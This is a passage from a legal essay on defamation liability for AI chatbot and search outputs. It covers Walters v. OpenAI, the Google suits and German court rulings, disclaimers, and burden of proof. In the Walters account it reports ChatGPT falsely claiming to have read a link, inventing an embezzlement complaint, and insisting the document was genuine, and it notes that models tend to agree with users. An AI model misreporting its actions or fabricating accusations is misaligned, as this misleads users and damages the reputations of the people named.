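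Binns and Edwards propose a related public duty. It would forbid developers, and the companies that deploy their models, from polluting the information environment by allowing fabricated claims "without reasonable care". A developer that had taken such care would have a defence. Binns and Edwards see a possible starting point in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of false content.

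A duty of truthfulness is harder to justify under Article 19 than a duty to protect reputation, because a state would have to connect it to a listed aim such as public health or other people's rights. That connection is easy to make for answers about drug doses, but not for every factual error. The state would also have to decide which account of a disputed fact is true. A requirement to test models against court records raises few worries, but a ministry that grades answers about its own conduct would have the power that Bassini fears.

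### What an accuracy rule leaves out

The main objection to replacing defamation with an accuracy rule is that it would remove the defences defamation law provides. Suppose a newspaper investigates a minister, concludes after careful checks that the minister took a bribe, and publishes the story. A chatbot summarises the article faithfully, and the minister demands a correction from both companies. If the story is wrong, section 4 of the Defamation Act may still protect the newspaper. Under a pure accuracy rule, the newspaper's care would be no defence, and the chatbot's developer, facing a possible fine, would probably delete the summary before anyone established whether the story was true.

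A state would have difficulty showing that a restriction was necessary if it let its officials avoid General Comment 34's public-interest defence by complaining about inaccurate data. This objection matters a great deal for disputed claims about powerful people but little for the nurse, since a false claim about a conviction has no public value.

The GDPR is less strict than a pure accuracy rule because it requires only reasonable steps. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice also held that people who want a search engine to stop linking to a page they say is false must provide evidence that the information is manifestly inaccurate. The search engine doesn't have to investigate for them. A minister who merely denied the bribe would not meet that standard. But the case concerned links to other people's pages, and a developer whose model composes its own sentences may not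 get the same leniency.

The fuller reply relies on Article 85 of the GDPR, which requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and information. They must provide any necessary exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic or literary expression, and these can cover the accuracy principle and the rights to correction and erasure. Article 17 separately excludes the right to erasure where processing is necessary for freedom of expression.

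This answer is good for the newspaper but weaker for the chatbot, because the mandatory exemptions depend on the purpose of the processing, and answering whatever a user asks is not obviously journalism. The Court of Justice has defined journalism broadly, as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public, but a private reply to one person may not qualify. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court doubted that a search engine could use an earlier version of the exemption. Countries could write broader exemptions under Article 85's general instruction, but protection would then vary by country.

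The British version comes closest to reasonable publication. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the journalism exemption applies only if the company reasonably believes that publication would be in the public interest. The newspaper's editor can meet that condition for the bribery story. If a developer's model summarises the same story an hour later, nobody at the developer has formed a belief about it, so the summary could lose protection that the article keeps.

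## The developers' view that a warned user is not misled

Burk's argument was about the machine that produces the words, but OpenAI and Google have also made arguments in court about the people who read them. When Robby Starbuck sued Google over answers that falsely accused him of sexual assault, Google accepted for the sake of its motion that AI output can be defamatory. According to the judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Google then argued that no reasonable person could have relied on those answers, because it warns users about accuracy.

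Developers reason that a user who knows an answer may be wrong will treat it as something to check. They can draw on American law, under which words are defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take them to describe actual facts about someone. A federal appeals court used this rule to dismiss a complaint about a television remark that a news network "really literally is paid Russian propaganda", because no reasonable viewer would have taken the remark literally. Developers want courts to give similar weight to context when they judge a chatbot's answer.

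The developers also stress the user's part in producing the answer. The model responds to a prompt, and OpenAI's terms of use give users rights in the output and make them responsible for it. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024) quotes OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool", which would make an answer more like the user's rough notes than a publication. And if the user checks the answer and rejects it, nobody thinks less of the person it describes.

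The position also has a practical side. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) relies on an expert witness, Christopher Jules White, who reported that a developer cannot feasibly monitor the accuracy of answers as the model generates them. In White's opinion, trying to do so would undercut the speed that makes the product useful. If that is right, a warning is one of the few precautions that can apply to every answer.

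### Fred Riehl's request

A Georgia case was the first full test of this position. On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state over his office's investigations of it. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who edited the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com and sat on the foundation's board, wanted a summary of the complaint.

Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and gave it only a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and that he should consult a lawyer. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have read the document, and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. He asked once more whether it could read the link, and it answered yes and named the treasurer as Mark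 Walters.

Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights and had been Riehl's friend for more than a decade. He had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of stealing from it. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), ChatGPT also supplied the complete text of a complaint in a nonexistent case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*.

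Riehl had seen plenty of warnings:

- A notice at sign-up or log-in told users that ChatGPT might generate incorrect information.
- The terms of use, which he accepted again that day when he bought a subscription, cautioned that output might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts".
- A line below the text box repeated much the same warning throughout the conversation.
- ChatGPT itself told him that it could not open links and, later, that its knowledge stopped in September 2021.

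He had also used ChatGPT since January and had seen it give "flat-out fictional" answers before.

Riehl testified that he knew at once that the summary had nothing to do with the complaint, and that Walters had no role in the foundation's finances. He searched online for the accusation and found nothing. The case number ChatGPT gave him belonged to an unrelated case. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who confirmed that the story was "completely made up". When Riehl challenged ChatGPT, it still responded that the document appeared to be "a genuine legal complaint". The checking took about an hour and a half, according to the ABA Journal, and he never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters entered the same requests and could not reproduce it.

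This account fits less well with Riehl's further testimony that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. OpenAI argued in a footnote that no reasonable user could have read the answer that way. But the suspicion was not absurd. Riehl could see that the summary did not match his document, but that alone did not prove that nobody had sued Walters. He became certain only after he had spoken to Gottlieb.

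### The grounds on which OpenAI won

Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. The Georgia court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but on May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed facts leave nothing for a jury to decide.

The judge's main ground was that "a reasonable reader in [the journalist]'s position" could not have concluded that the output communicated actual facts, as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports. She relied on the general disclaimers, ChatGPT's statements that it could not open the link and knew nothing after its cutoff date, Riehl's experience of earlier errors, and his admission that he did not believe the story. She held that this ground "alone is sufficient" for OpenAI to win, as Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case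 against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports.

She also found that Walters had not proved negligence. Georgia law required him to show what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, and that OpenAI had fallen short of them. He offered no evidence of either and did not rebut White. He argued instead that OpenAI was careless to release a chatbot it knew would invent things. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, since a developer would have to pay for every mistaken output "no matter the care it took". This ground was also enough by itself to defeat the claim, because even a private claimant in Georgia has to prove negligence. But it depended on a gap in Walters's evidence, which a claimant with an expert on safer designs might fill.

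On actual malice, Walters first denied that he was a public figure for this purpose. He was well known in the gun-rights world, but there had been no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT invented one. He drew a comparison with the Enron scandal, which was about corporate fraud, not energy trading, although Enron traded energy. His argument was reasonable, and it matters for other victims because a model can link a well-known person to a scandal that nobody has discussed. Cason held, however, that his commentary and large audience made him at least a limited-purpose public figure, meaning someone who counts as public on certain subjects.

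Walters also argued that OpenAI's warnings proved actual malice, because a company that constantly tells users its product makes things up knows it is spreading falsehoods. He quoted Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, who had said publicly that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone else alive. The judge saw the warnings as evidence of care, and found nothing to suggest that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer was probably false. The lack of actual malice was enough to defeat Walters's claim, but it would not defeat a claim by a private person who could prove negligence and actual loss.

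Finally, Walters could not recover damages, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* lists as a further independent ground for the judgment. He admitted under questioning that the answer had not harmed him. American law often presumes harm when a false statement accuses someone of a crime, but Loeb & Loeb explain that Cason found that this admission rebutted the presumption. Walters could not recover punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia requires, and had not proved actual malice.

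Any one of the four grounds would have ended Walters's case, but the nurse would face only two of them. She is a private figure, so she could recover her losses without proving actual malice, and her lost job is actual damage. She would still have to prove negligence and show that a reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact. She is in a much stronger position than Walters on the second point, because the clinic manager had no inside knowledge, believed the answer and acted on it. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks Walters's case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance about other claims.

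### What a general warning leaves the reader to work out

Cason wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". A careful reader would try to verify it, but many statements that deserve checking are still statements of fact, such as a damaging reference that an employer receives from a former ward manager.

A warning that appears under every answer also doesn't help the manager identify the false ones. Suppose a chatbot answers a hundred questions about job applicants' criminal records and gets five wrong (the numbers are invented). A manager who ignores the warning will believe the five false answers, but rejecting every answer would mean discarding ninety-five true ones. To tell which answers are true, the manager has to check them some other way.

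OpenAI draws a similar distinction in its argument about fault. It accepts that it knew ChatGPT would make some mistakes, but denies that it therefore knew the answer about Walters was false. That reasoning is sound, but it also applies to readers, who can know that some answers are false without knowing that a particular one is. OpenAI can reply that the legal questions differ, since fault depends on what the company knew and defamatory meaning on how a reader would understand the words. Even so, it is asking a court to infer more from a reader's general knowledge of errors than from its own.

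The accusation can do harm even if the manager doesn't believe it. If two applicants are equally good and the manager thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the nurse stole drugs, she can easily choose the other applicant. A warning might lower the manager's confidence from near certainty to that level and still leave the nurse without the job. Riehl's case was unusual because checking made him certain that the claim was false. He had the real complaint, knew the people involved and could telephone the head of the foundation, and he still needed about ninety minutes.

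Specific warnings are more useful than general ones, and Cason was right to give weight to ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link. But ChatGPT then contradicted that statement by claiming to have read the document. An inexperienced user might reasonably have thought the second attempt had worked.

This also weakens the argument from the prompt. OpenAI told the court in an earlier brief that Riehl "continued to push ChatGPT" past its warnings. He did, but he was asking for a summary of a real document, and he did not suggest embezzlement or mention Walters until ChatGPT had named him. The terms of use might make Riehl responsible for what he did with the answer, but they could not settle what OpenAI owed Walters, because Walters never agreed to them. Volokh made the same point about waivers.

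### Google's claim about ordinary users

Google has made a broader version of the argument in *Keene v. Google*, a case before a federal judge in Illinois. As Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026), the company argued in a brief of January 12, 2026, that its AI Overviews could not have defamed a man, because the accompanying disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that the Overviews convey facts.

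*Walters* only partly supports this view. Cason asked about a reader in Riehl's position, who had the clues of his history with the product, the unreadable link and a cutoff date before the lawsuit. Someone who types a name into a search engine may have none of those clues. An AI Overview appears above links to web pages, where people go to look things up, and it can draw on pages published that week. If a reader lacks Riehl's knowledge, developers have to rely almost entirely on the disclaimer.

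OpenAI's argument is about ordinary users, so it also needs evidence about them. OpenAI supported it with the wording of its warnings and the testimony of one experienced journalist. It cited no measurements of how often people check answers or whether a warning makes them check more. The most useful test would show people a false accusation against a stranger, with the warning visible to only half of them, and record how many believed it, how many checked it and how many would still hire the person. If the two groups behaved alike, the warning would be a weak reason to conclude that a reasonable reader was not misled.

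Starbuck's complaint contains a little evidence against Google's view, though no court has tested that evidence. He alleges that a woman asked him whether the assault allegations described by a Google AI tool were real. Asking him was a sensible way to check, but it also shows that she took the accusation seriously enough to raise it. He also says that such a tool led another person to believe that Starbuck had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The judge declined to apply *Walters* before the parties had gathered evidence about what Google's users saw.

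Any such evidence would also soon be out of date. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the finding about reasonable users to become harder to sustain as people come to rely on AI for everyday and professional decisions. Riehl was using a 2023 model that could not search the web. As models improve, a user who has received hundreds of correct answers has more reason to trust the next one, even if the warning below it has not changed.

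### Selling answers and disowning them

Walters complained that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while telling users not to rely on it. The two messages can be consistent, because many tasks are slow to do but quick to check. A lawyer can ask for a summary of a long contract and compare it with the text, and a programmer can run the code a model has written. A tool that is often wrong can still save them time, and a warning to check the result is honest advice about how to use it.

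The manager's question about a criminal record is different, because checking the answer takes as much work as finding the record without the chatbot. The answer saves time only if the manager relies on it without checking. A developer that lets its model answer such questions therefore offers a service useful mainly to people who disregard the warning. It could instead have the model decline or direct the manager to the proper records office, without making the product less useful for contracts and code.

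The think tank AEI defends Cason's ruling on the ground that it rewards companies for being open about their products' limits. A rule that treated every warning as an admission of fault would indeed discourage developers from disclosing those limits. But warnings are easy to add, and a careless developer can use the same words as a careful one. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, this whole type of lawsuit is "moot". Developers would then have less reason to spend money on preventing false accusations. It would be better to count warnings as one precaution among several. According to Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026), a Munich court has already held that telling users to double-check does not remove Google's liability.

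### The newspaper that calls its story a rumour

Newspapers used disclaimers long before AI companies did. If a paper reports "a rumour, which we could not confirm, that the nurse stole the drugs", it must still prove under English law that she stole them. It may have a defence of publication on a matter of public interest, but the disclaimer alone does not establish that defence. Walters compared OpenAI to "the neighborhood gossip" who begins by admitting that the story may not be true. He argued that libel law would look very different if a "liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough.

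American courts are more receptive to cautious wording. OpenAI cites a 1980 federal appeal decision that courts "must give weight to cautionary terms" when deciding how readers would understand a statement. In a Pennsylvania case, the court found that a disclaimer full of phrases such as "we do not know" kept the statement from being defamatory. The closest precedent for OpenAI's argument is a 2021 New York case in which the publisher had disclaimed the accuracy of any information in the document.

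Even under these American decisions, it matters how closely the caution is tied to the accusation. From "We do not know whether she did it", readers learn how much support a particular claim has. ChatGPT gave Riehl a named defendant, an office he had supposedly held and detailed allegations, all stated without doubt. The warning was in a separate line that also appeared beneath its correct answers. A newspaper that printed "some of our stories may be wrong" under its title every morning would be doing much the same, since its readers already know that and still believe most of what they read.

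### Understanding an accusation and believing it

Riehl understood ChatGPT's output as an accusation that Walters had embezzled money, but he did not believe it. Legal systems disagree about whether a reader's disbelief should defeat a defamation claim.

Georgia law defines defamation partly by how readers understood the statement. OpenAI relied on *Sigmon v. Womack* (1981) for the rule that a statement is not defamatory if its readers did not take it as factual. The rule makes sense because a reputation exists in other people's minds and is unharmed if none of them changes their opinion.

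Delaware law requires only that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory, so Adams held that Starbuck did not have to claim that anyone had believed Google's answers. This rule is sensible because an accusation is still the kind of statement that damages a reputation, even if it first reaches a loyal friend. A claimant also should not have to find a witness willing to admit in court that they believed something vile. The reader's disbelief can still reduce the damages.

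English law reaches a result closer to Georgia's, though for different reasons. The meaning of the words depends on how an ordinary reasonable reader would understand them, so Riehl's own opinion would not settle it. But under the Defamation Act 2013 the claimant must also show serious harm to reputation, and Tedone expects this to be difficult when the only reader did not believe the statement. Under the older law, which presumed damage, Riehl's disbelief would usually have lowered the award without defeating the claim.

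The choice between these rules matters more for chatbots than for newspapers. Some of a newspaper's thousands of readers will have believed a false story, so one sceptic makes little difference. A chatbot's answer may have only one reader, and under Georgia's rule that reader's reaction decides the case. Readers who disbelieve an accusation are also probably the most likely to mention it to the person accused, as friends and colleagues would. An employer who believes it can hire someone else without ever explaining why. Cases like Walters's are therefore more likely to reach a court than cases like the nurse's.

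## Truth as a defence: who answers for a machine's statement and who must prove it

Even if a reader believed every word of an answer, the developer wins if the words were true. That defence would fail for the answer about the nurse, because the court's records show that it convicted her colleague. Other accusations are harder to settle. Suppose the chatbot had written that she stole drugs and that the hospital dealt with it quietly. No court would have a record of it, and after a few years perhaps nobody could establish what happened. The result would then depend on which side had to prove its version.

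### The burden of proof in three countries

In England the publisher has to prove that the words are true, so it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Under the US Constitution, the claimant often has to prove that they are false. *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986) concerned articles in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* that linked a businessman, Maurice Hepps, to organised crime. Pennsylvania law required the newspaper to prove that the articles were true. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that when a newspaper writes about a matter of public concern, even a private claimant must prove that the story is false.

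Justice O'Connor's majority opinion focused on cases that the evidence cannot settle. Whoever has the burden of proof will lose those cases, so the law must either leave some false stories unpunished or punish some true ones. The Court preferred to leave false stories unpunished, because publishers who feared they could not prove a true story would not publish it. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that this would protect a malicious publisher who picked accusations nobody could disprove.

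*Hepps* may not help a developer against someone like the nurse. The Court left open whether its rule covers defendants outside the media, and a private answer about one job applicant may not be a matter of public concern. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt, but a former employee had filed for bankruptcy, not the contractor. The lead opinion did not regard that report as a matter of public concern, and a chatbot's answer to a clinic manager is much like it. State law would then decide who must prove truth or falsity, and many states make the claimant prove falsity anyway.

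German courts start from the same position as American courts but make an exception that covers most defamation. If a factual claim damages someone's reputation, the person who made it must prove that it is true. Civil courts take this burden of proof from sections 186 and 187 of the Criminal Code, which deal with damaging falsehoods, but do not apply the criminal penalties.

An order against Elon Musk's company xAI, LG Hamburg (2025), shows how quickly the burden of proof can decide a case ("LG" stands for *Landgericht*, a regional court). In August 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, which went to court over the claim that taxpayers finance it, as heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.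 Because the court considered the claim damaging in its context, xAI had to support it. xAI had an opportunity to respond but submitted nothing on the point, so the court treated the claim as untrue and banned it in an interim order.

The fact that an AI had written the reply made no difference to LG Hamburg. In the court's view, users would not discount Grok's statements for that reason, and would give them particular weight because Grok presented them as based on facts.

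### A company with no evidence of its own

A newspaper sued for libel can check its reporter's notes and contact the sources. A developer whose model fabricated a claim has no notes or sources to turn to, because nobody researched the claim.

This doesn't rule out the truth defence, which depends on whether the words are true, not on what the publisher knew when they appeared. A developer can start its research after the nurse sues and rely on whatever it finds. If the model guessed that she had a conviction and she did have one, the developer would win in England even though nobody had checked.

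The burden of proof matters when that research finds nothing. If the chatbot had generated a claim that the nurse stole something and the hospital covered it up, the developer would lose in England and Germany. In an American state that makes claimants prove falsity, she would lose unless a jury believed her denial. She can obtain an official certificate showing that she has no convictions, but not one showing that she has never stolen anything. The American rule is therefore hardest on people who face vague accusations.

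The reason for the American rule also applies less well to fabricated claims. The Supreme Court wanted to protect publishers who have good grounds for a true story but cannot prove it, such as a reporter whose source will not testify. An accusation that a model composed from general patterns has no such grounds and would be true only by luck. Making the developer prove that such accusations are true would deter very little true speech that anyone had reason to believe. The developer also knows more than the nurse about how the model produced the answer, which is close to Lord Nicholls's practical reason for requiring newspapers to prove that they published responsibly.

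The argument changes if the model has summarised real reporting, such as the newspaper story about the minister's bribe. The developer has the article but not the newspaper's documents and witnesses, so having to prove the bribe would push it towards deleting the summary, as a pure accuracy rule would. A fair rule would put the burden of proof on a developer that can show no source for an accusation, and would be more lenient towards one that can show a serious source. None of the three countries has adopted that rule.

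### Two publishers and somebody else's scam

LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court's judgment of 28 May 2026 in case 26 O 869/26, is the fullest judicial treatment of these questions so far. The claimants were a publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and a related company that publishes books and magazines on technology and history as GeraMond.

On 20 January 2026, someone searched for the shop's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes". It described the shop as known for dubious business practices, linked it to other companies that supposedly ran subscription traps, and added that the firm often changed its name and web address. It advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to consult a lawyer if necessary. Another search six days later produced a different text, about unexpected bills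 for "Premium Gold packages" after telephone calls that many customers could not remember.

Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and never mentioned the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the companies in the overview or claimed that they kept changing their names.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews were different, and one included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

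The publishers sued under German civil law for an order to stop the claims. They could not use the GDPR because it protects only human beings, so a company defamed by a model's output cannot rely on European data protection law instead.

### Why the text counted as Google's own

Under German law, courts can order a person who causes an unlawful interference with someone's rights to stop, even if that person is not at fault. But they require a search engine that only helps people find other people's pages to act only after it receives specific notice of an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule applied to it because AI Overviews present information from third parties.

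PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* divides the court's answer into three grounds:

1. The overview summarised and evaluated the search results in its own words and under its own headings. It answered the question with "Yes" and added advice that followed no source's structure. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
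2. The overview contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, above all the link between the publishers and the other companies.
3. The publishers would otherwise have had inadequate protection. They could not sue the law firm, whose article was not about them, and Google would have had to act only on obvious violations.

LG München I had already attributed the text to Google on the first two grounds. It used the third, the lack of protection, as a reason not to extend the leniency of earlier rulings.

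Volokh made a similar argument under American law about who authored an AI's words. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough", but not the theory of liability. The theory is most convincing where the sources do not contain the claim, because only Google can then have made it. The point about wording and structure applies much more broadly, because every summary uses its own words. On that ground alone, Google would also answer for a summary that reported its sources perfectly.

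### The autocomplete and search engine rulings

Two decisions of Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, were obstacles for the publishers. In 2018 it held that search engines need not check pages before listing them. People need search engines to cope with the amount of material online, and an operator usually cannot investigate what a page says because it has no contact with whoever wrote it. A general duty to check could make the business impossible.

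LG München I accepted this reasoning for lists of links but found that neither part applied to an AI Overview. The links already make the internet usable, and the overview is an optional extra. Google can also compare the overview with the pages behind it without contacting any author. At the hearing, Google argued that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but it offered no evidence for this.

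The 2013 autocomplete ruling was closer, because autocomplete also produces something of its own. The Federal Court of Justice had accepted that Google is in principle responsible for its suggestions, since its program combines the words, but only for what it could reasonably prevent. Normally, this meant Google had to act once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich judges replied that an AI Overview goes well beyond a suggested search, because it answers the user's question instead of only completing it.

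The judgment is less sweeping than the headlines about direct liability suggest. The court left open whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when someone gives notice, because the publishers had complained twice. It rejected only the further condition that the violation must be obvious. If a higher court adopts the notice requirement, someone like the nurse, who loses her job before she hears of the claim, will have no right to an order for that period.

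### Whether the links corrected the answer

Google argued that sensible users can see from the links that an overview is based on other people's pages, and know not to trust AI blindly. LG München I answered with a rule from press law. Because many people read only a newspaper's front page, a publisher is liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court reasoned that an AI Overview is also complete in itself, and that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

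The judges also noted that the overview gave no indication that it might be unreliable. The case therefore did not involve an answer that expressed doubt about the accusation itself, for example by stating that no source had been found for the link to the other companies. Their main reason would still apply if the overview had carried a general warning, because people are not normally excused for making a claim just because further research could disprove it.

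### Sorting fact from opinion

The publishers challenged ten statements. The court first had to classify each one as fact or opinion, because only factual claims can be true or false. It treated a statement as factual if evidence could prove it. Where fact and judgement were inseparable, it treated the whole statement as opinion if the judgement dominated.

| Statement about the publishers | Type | Result |
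|---|---|---|
| They commit scams or are known for dubious practices | Opinion | Banned, because it rested on a false link |
| They are connected with the other companies | Fact | Banned, because an affidavit contradicted it |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Banned, because no facts supported it |
| They send bills based on telephone calls that never happened | Fact | Banned, because the cited article was about someone else |
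| They demand payment again after customers have paid; they keep changing names; they withhold paid content; nobody can reach them (four statements) | Fact | Banned, because Google could not show that they were true |
| They work with a debt collector | Fact | Not banned, because the publishers had not shown that it was false |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts by dubious means | At most an inference by readers | Not banned, because the court did not find it in the text |

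The burden of proof mattered most for the complaints about customer service. Google produced reviews in which customers complained that they had paid for subscriptions and not received them. Some of those customers may well have been right, but the reviewers were unknown and the review sites had not checked their stories. Google also did not show that it, or its AI, had examined the claims. The court therefore treated the claims as untrue for the purposes of the case, without finding that they were false. Under *Hepps*, if it applied, the publishers would have had to disprove the claims, perhaps with customer records.

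The German exception did not cover the claim about the debt collector. Many respectable firms use debt collectors, so the claim did not damage the publishers enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. The publishers therefore had to show that the claim was false, but their affidavit did not mention it.

The other refusal is harder to understand. The first overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends by warning of a known scam that sells subscriptions by dubious means and collects debts. The publishers had asked the court to ban nearly the same claim. Perhaps the judges thought the sentence described the scam and not the publishers, although it tells readers to be careful in dealing with Verlagshaus24. They held that the law cannot forbid an opinion that readers form for themselves. That principle is sound, but readers of this overview had very little left to infer.

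### Speech that expresses nobody's conviction

Before banning the opinions, LG München I had to weigh the publishers' reputation against Google's freedom of expression. It accepted that a foreign company can rely on that freedom, but gave Google's interest less weight because an algorithm had generated the opinions and no person had formed them. The court regarded AI search mainly as a business activity and only secondarily as participation in public debate.

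This is reasonable if the speaker's interest is the only one that counts. Aswad and Bassini would add the reader's interest, which exists whether or not anyone holds the view expressed. The court did not weigh that interest separately. The omission made little difference here, since readers gain nothing from a false link to a scam. But it could matter when an AI overview draws a harsh but fair conclusion from a minister's actual record. If courts discount that opinion merely because software produced it, the minister could suppress criticism that a newspaper columnist would be free to publish.

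### The appeal, and what other German courts have decided

The Munich judgment is an interim injunction, so the publishers had to make their case credible, which an affidavit can do, but did not have to prove it as they would at a full trial. Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal. In a statement quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, the company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* notes that Google did not explain how to tell the two apart. It is unclear whether Google has filed the appeal, and no decision on one appears to have followed by early December 2026.

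The Frankfurt Regional Court had considered the same product under competition law on 10 September 2025. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, it accepted that false AI texts can unlawfully obstruct a business, because users who find their answer in the overview may no longer visit the business's own website. But PPC Land reports that the claim failed because the summary turned out not to be false. The developer could therefore rely on truth as a defence, regardless of who had written the text.

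LG Berlin II (2026) can be reconciled with the Munich judgment, issued four days earlier, because it concerned trademark law. A perfume company complained that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, named cheap imitations of its scents. The court held that Google did not control the content of the texts and had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. Under trademark law, the perfume company had to show that Google had used the trademarks in its own commercial communication, as an advertiser does. A company can be responsible for a false statement without advertising anything. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, both decisions follow the principle that a provider loses the special protection of a search engine when the output appears to be its own statement.

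### An accurate summary of a false source

In the Munich case, the overview had departed from its sources. Suppose a chatbot instead accurately summarises a local website's false report that the nurse has a conviction. The English repetition rule treats the developer like the newspaper that quoted a porter, so the developer must prove that the nurse has a conviction, not just that the website reported one.

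The rule prevents people from spreading a damaging story while disclaiming responsibility for it. The nurse suffers the same loss whether the manager reads the accusation on the website or in a summary. A chatbot may increase the harm, because it can repeat an accusation from a page nobody visited to every employer who asks about her. American courts have a similar rule, subject to Section 230.

In the Munich case, Google argued that it had only passed on what customers had written in their reviews. The judges replied that Google had adopted the complaints by turning them into its own statements, in words the reviewers had not used. An overview could have made the weaker claim that "several reviewers complain that they paid and received nothing" instead of "the company withholds paid content". An English court would still ask whether the complaints were justified, but the reader would at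 least know how much evidence there was.

The repetition rule has exceptions. English and American law protect fair and accurate reports of court proceedings, even if a witness lied, because the public needs to know what happens in court. A newspaper that relies on this exception must show that its report matches the proceedings, but it need not show that the witness was right. The same reasoning could protect a chatbot's accurate summary of a trial, but it would not protect a summary that attributed her colleague's conviction to the nurse.

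### One answer about two people

An AI-generated statement can also be defamatory if it combines facts that are each true of a different person. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, filed in Maryland in 2023, the aerospace educator Jeffery Battle sued over an AI-written answer in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The answer combined his career with the criminal record of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. The case went to private arbitration in 2024, so there was no public ruling on whether Microsoft could plead truth.

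Microsoft should not be able to defend Bing's statement about the educator by showing that the conviction was true of someone else. The truth defence depends on whether the statement is true of the person readers take it to describe. In *Newstead v London Express Newspaper* (1940), an English newspaper had reported the bigamy conviction of Harold Newstead, "a Camberwell man". The report was true of one Harold Newstead from Camberwell, but the newspaper was liable to another man of that name who also lived there. The jury awarded him a farthing. Microsoft's position was worse because the newspaper had only described one man incompletely, while Bing had given the educator's own career alongside the conviction, so readers could hardly think of anyone else.

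An ordinary list of search results causes less confusion than a single paragraph about "Battle". The list may show a page about the educator above one about the convicted man, but anyone who opens both can see the different ages, cities and careers, which the single paragraph leaves out.

A German court has since ruled on a similar mix-up. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes the case of a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital. In August 2026 a colleague told him that searching his name with the word for "suspension" produced an answer saying he had a criminal conviction and had been involved in several employment disputes. All of it concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter did not help. On 24 September the Aachen Regional Court followed the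 Munich reasoning and issued an interim injunction.

The Aachen judges thought Google could easily have found the mistake. They wrote that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, it would have learned that the claims were false. That may be true in this case, where the judges already knew that someone else had been prosecuted. But the method is risky in general, because models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. If a minister who really took a bribe denied it, the model might withdraw a true statement. It would be safer to give the model the underlying documents and have it check whether they describe the same person.

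### An opinion built on invented facts

Suppose the chatbot had added that the nurse "cannot be trusted with medicines". No evidence could prove this true or false the way a court record proves a conviction, so the truth defence doesn't apply directly. General Comment 34 would keep such statements out of defamation law. But a manager who reads the opinion next to an invented conviction will assume it is based on that conviction.

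Courts therefore examine the facts behind an opinion. LG München I banned describing the publishers as dubious because the description rested mainly on their supposed link to the other companies. The US Supreme Court similarly held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that the words "in my opinion" do not protect a statement that implies a false fact. Neither court had to decide whether the opinion itself was correct.

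In March 2026, the Federal Court of Justice allowed a critical assessment that came with no reasons. The Munich judges distinguished that decision because the overview gave false reasons. A developer might therefore reduce its risk by making its model's answers vaguer, such as by calling a business "dubious" without an explanation. Readers would then have a worse answer and no facts to check. Courts could prevent this by treating an unexplained accusation in a factual answer as implying that supporting facts exist.

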